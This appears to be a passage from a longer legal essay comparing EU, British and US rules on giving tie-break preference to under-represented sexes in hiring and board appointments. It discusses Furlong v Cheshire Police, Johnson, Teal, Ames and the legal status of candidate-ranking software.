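The case law allows member states to prefer one of two equals. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* makes the preference compulsory when certain companies choose directors. It covers listed companies except small and medium-sized ones. Each member state had to set one of two targets for 30 June 2026. The under-represented sex should hold either at least 40 percent of non-executive seats, whose holders supervise the company but don't manage it from day to day, or at least 33 percent of all board seats.

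A company below its target has to do three things:

1. It sets clear and neutral criteria before the selection begins and applies them throughout, including when it draws up a shortlist.
2. It compares the candidates' qualifications under those criteria.
3. If two candidates are equally qualified, it gives priority to the one from the under-represented sex, unless exceptional reasons favour the other. Another diversity policy can be such a reason.

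An unsuccessful candidate can ask the company for the selection criteria and the comparison of candidates. If a rejected woman presents facts suggesting that she was as qualified as the man chosen, the company must prove that it followed the tie-break rule.

Companies may not choose weaker candidates to reach the 40 percent target, even though it looks like proportional representation, and the European Union does not want them punished for missing it if they followed the procedure. The reference population is simply the two sexes, rather than the applicants or the qualified people, which makes it unlike any of those considered for the eight applicants. The target is also below half. Because boards are small, it is rounded to the nearest whole number of seats, so three women out of eight non-executive directors are enough, although that is only 37.5 percent.

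If u5 and u6 were candidates for such a board, the company would have to give u6 priority as long as it rated them equally qualified. If the company thought u5's extra 0.01 made u5 the better candidate, the tie-break would not apply. The company can therefore influence the outcome by how finely it grades candidates, which may be why losing candidates can demand to see the comparison.

By October 2025, women held 38.2 percent of non-executive seats in large listed companies, up from 34.8 percent in 2022, and 33.6 percent of all seats, according to Agence Europe's *European Institute for Gender Equality notes progress on boards of directors* (2026). Before the deadline, the average was close to the target for non-executive seats and just above the target for all seats. But EIGE's report on these figures, *Gender balance in business and finance 2025*, notes that several member states lag behind.

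Many governments also missed the 28 December 2024 deadline for adopting the law itself. Shortly before companies' June 2026 deadline for reaching the targets, Melis reported in *Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance* that 18 of the 27 member states had passed the necessary rules. According to the law firm Garrigues, the new obligations for listed companies in Poland date from 18 August 2026, seven weeks after the companies' deadline. The tie-break rule therefore can't explain much of the rise since 2022. Several countries already had their own binding quotas, and the European Union noted in 2022 that progress had been much faster where binding measures existed.

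### 127 equal candidates in Cheshire

In Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group in recruitment or promotion. The favoured candidate must be as qualified as the other candidate, the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be a proportionate way of reducing the disadvantage or under-representation.

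The first case in England and Wales to apply the section was *Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, which an Employment Tribunal decided in February 2019. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, had applied to become a constable in 2017. The force received 675 applications. Candidates answered a written questionnaire, then took scored tests and exercises at an assessment centre, then had an interview. The interviewers recorded detailed evidence on each candidate, but the force reduced it to a pass or fail and treated all 127 who passed, 77 men and 50 women, as equal.

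The force then filled its next intakes in this order:

1. candidates who were female, from an ethnic minority, LGBT or disabled;
2. candidates who spoke English as a second language;
3. people who already worked for the force;
4. everyone else, by assessment centre score.

Furlong passed the interview but did not get a place.

The tribunal accepted that the force had reason to act. In 2017, women made up 31 percent of its officers and 51 percent of Cheshire's population, while ethnic minorities made up 1.3 percent of officers and 3.1 percent of the population. Furlong's side wanted to measure representation among people appointed after an interview, but the tribunal measured it among the force's constables because the force was trying to change who served in it. For u5 and u6, this means women's share of the eight applicants matters less than their share of the employer's staff in that job.

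The force nevertheless failed all three conditions. The interview forms showed large differences among the 127. Panels called one result a "weak pass" and another borderline, and wrote that a third candidate, who also passed, was not ready for the role. Others gave excellent answers throughout. The fourth step also undermined the force's case, because if everyone who passed was equally good, there was no reason to rank the remaining candidates by assessment centre score.

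A paralegal for Furlong's solicitors applied the previous year's scoring method to the interview forms. She gave Furlong 76 percent and calculated that 56 of the 85 places would have gone to others before him. The tribunal doubted that the old method fitted the new forms exactly, but concluded that he would probably have been appointed if the force had used the evidence it collected.

On the second condition, the tribunal found that the force did have a policy, because it systematically put the favoured groups first after the interviews. Government guidance allows an employer to be ready to use a tie-break in every recruitment round, but not to favour a group routinely. An employer can plan for ties between people like u5 and u6, but it can't create ties by setting a low pass mark. Under the guidance, for example, it would generally be wrong to treat two candidates as equal if they score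 71 and 91 percent on a test with a pass mark of 70.

The tribunal also found the measure disproportionate because earlier steps, such as outreach events and a mentoring scheme, were already working. It said the force should have assessed their effects or tried the preference on a smaller scale first. This finding is easier to dispute than the one about equal merit. The share of female officers rose from 29.2 percent in 2015 to 32.8 percent in 2018. At that pace, it would reach 51 percent about 15 years later.

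The law has not settled how close two candidates must be to count as equal. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, doesn't specify how narrow a score band must be for a force to treat everyone in it as equal. Its guidance says only that there is some flexibility, because demanding absolute equality would be unrealistic. Although *Furlong*, as an employment tribunal decision, doesn't bind other tribunals, its reasoning suggests that an employer could prefer u6 to u5 if nothing else in their applications separated them, but could not call u1 and u8 equal because both had passed a mark of 0.60.

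### The United States

The size of the gap matters less under American federal law. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the within-group scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery. It forbids employers that select candidates, and agencies that refer them, to adjust scores on employment tests, use different pass marks or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for small adjustments, so it forbids adding 0.02 to u6's score as well as adding 0.14 to every woman's.

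An employer's choice between candidates falls under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a California county agency's decision to promote Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. None of the agency's 238 skilled craft workers was a woman, and its affirmative action plan treated sex as one factor among several. Such an employer may still have grounds to promote the lower-scoring candidate, but since 1991 it has not been allowed to add points to her score.

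Joyce's and Johnson's scores were about as close as those of u5 and u6. But the decision depended on an affirmative action plan and a conspicuous imbalance in the workforce, not just on similar scores. An employer who relied on the decision today would take a considerable legal risk, because the court has since become much more hostile to group preferences.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a balanced final result is no defence for a test that disproportionately excludes one racial group. Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion to supervisor. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54 percent passed, compared with 80 percent of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The Court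 reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees did nothing for those the test had excluded.

The same reasoning applies to representation in a ranking. The lottery for equal average exposure, for example, mostly helps u3. If the employer reads only the first five applications and the scores are a poor guide to the job, the employer can't answer u8's complaint by pointing to u3. u8 would still need evidence that the scoring excludes women disproportionately, and a list of eight is too short to provide it.

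In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the focus on individuals to members of majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and later demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had also required her to show circumstances suggesting that her employer was one of the unusual ones that discriminate against majorities. The Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It did not decide whether Ames had suffered discrimination, but its ruling means that u5 can bring a claim under the same standard of proof as u6.

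Federal policy has since moved further against group-based measures. Disparate impact, the legal theory behind *Teal*, lets people challenge a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes their group and isn't justified by the job. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give enforcement of such claims low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal it, so rejected applicants can still sue on their own.

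The government has also targeted diverse slates, which are shortlists that must include members of certain groups. A promise that two of the first four applicants will be women is one such rule. In guidance from March 2025, the EEOC said that employers may not put someone on a slate, or leave them off it, because of race or sex. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against requiring a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups on interview lists. Such guidance doesn't bind the courts, but it shows which employers the government may pursue.

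### Software that ranks but does not choose

A recruiter who searches LinkedIn sees a ranked list of people and decides whom to contact. The software does not make the hiring decision, so it is unclear how far the rules on hiring apply to it.

European law may be more lenient about searching for candidates than about appointing them. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented. An interview is only an opportunity to get a job, and a higher place in search results is only a chance of being noticed. But LinkedIn's re-ranking, as the company described it in 2019, would fail both tests for appointments. It did more than break ties, since it could move a woman above a man however much higher he scored, and it worked automatically, with nobody checking for individual reasons to decide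 otherwise.

In Britain, much may depend on whether a search counts as recruitment. Section 159 defines recruitment as a process for deciding whether to offer someone a job, but the people in a search result often haven't applied for one. The official code of practice, which the Employment Tribunals quoted at length, permits outreach and targeted networking for under-represented groups without requiring equal merit. An employer could argue that showing more women to a recruiter is outreach. u5 could reply that the search is part of recruitment, because recruiters don't offer jobs to people they never see. The law is clearer for a shortlist of applicants, since government guidance describes using the tie-break for the last of 20 places. An employer who interviews five of the eight could use it in the same way to choose between u5 and u6.

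In American law, Section 106 applies to employment tests, and a score for how well a profile matches a search may or may not be one. Title VII also forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that tend to deprive them of opportunities because of their sex, which could cover u5's drop from fifth place to seventh. The company that supplies the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, as an agent of the employers that use it. That ruling only let the case proceed. California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, explicitly cover software that helps a person decide, so an employer there can't avoid them just because a recruiter makes the final choice.

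The safest way to help u6 is to use a method that ignores her gender. Software that rotated people with nearly equal scores would give her fifth place half the time, and it would treat two men or two women the same way. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted score bands for promotions in Chicago's fire department, reasoning that they remove meaningless distinctions between scores. But the employer's motive can still matter, because the Justice Department's guidance of July 2025 treats neutral criteria as unlawful if an organisation chooses them to favour a group. An employer has a good answer to that charge if it sets the width of a band from the measurement error in the scores, but not if it tries several widths and keeps the one that raises women's share the most.
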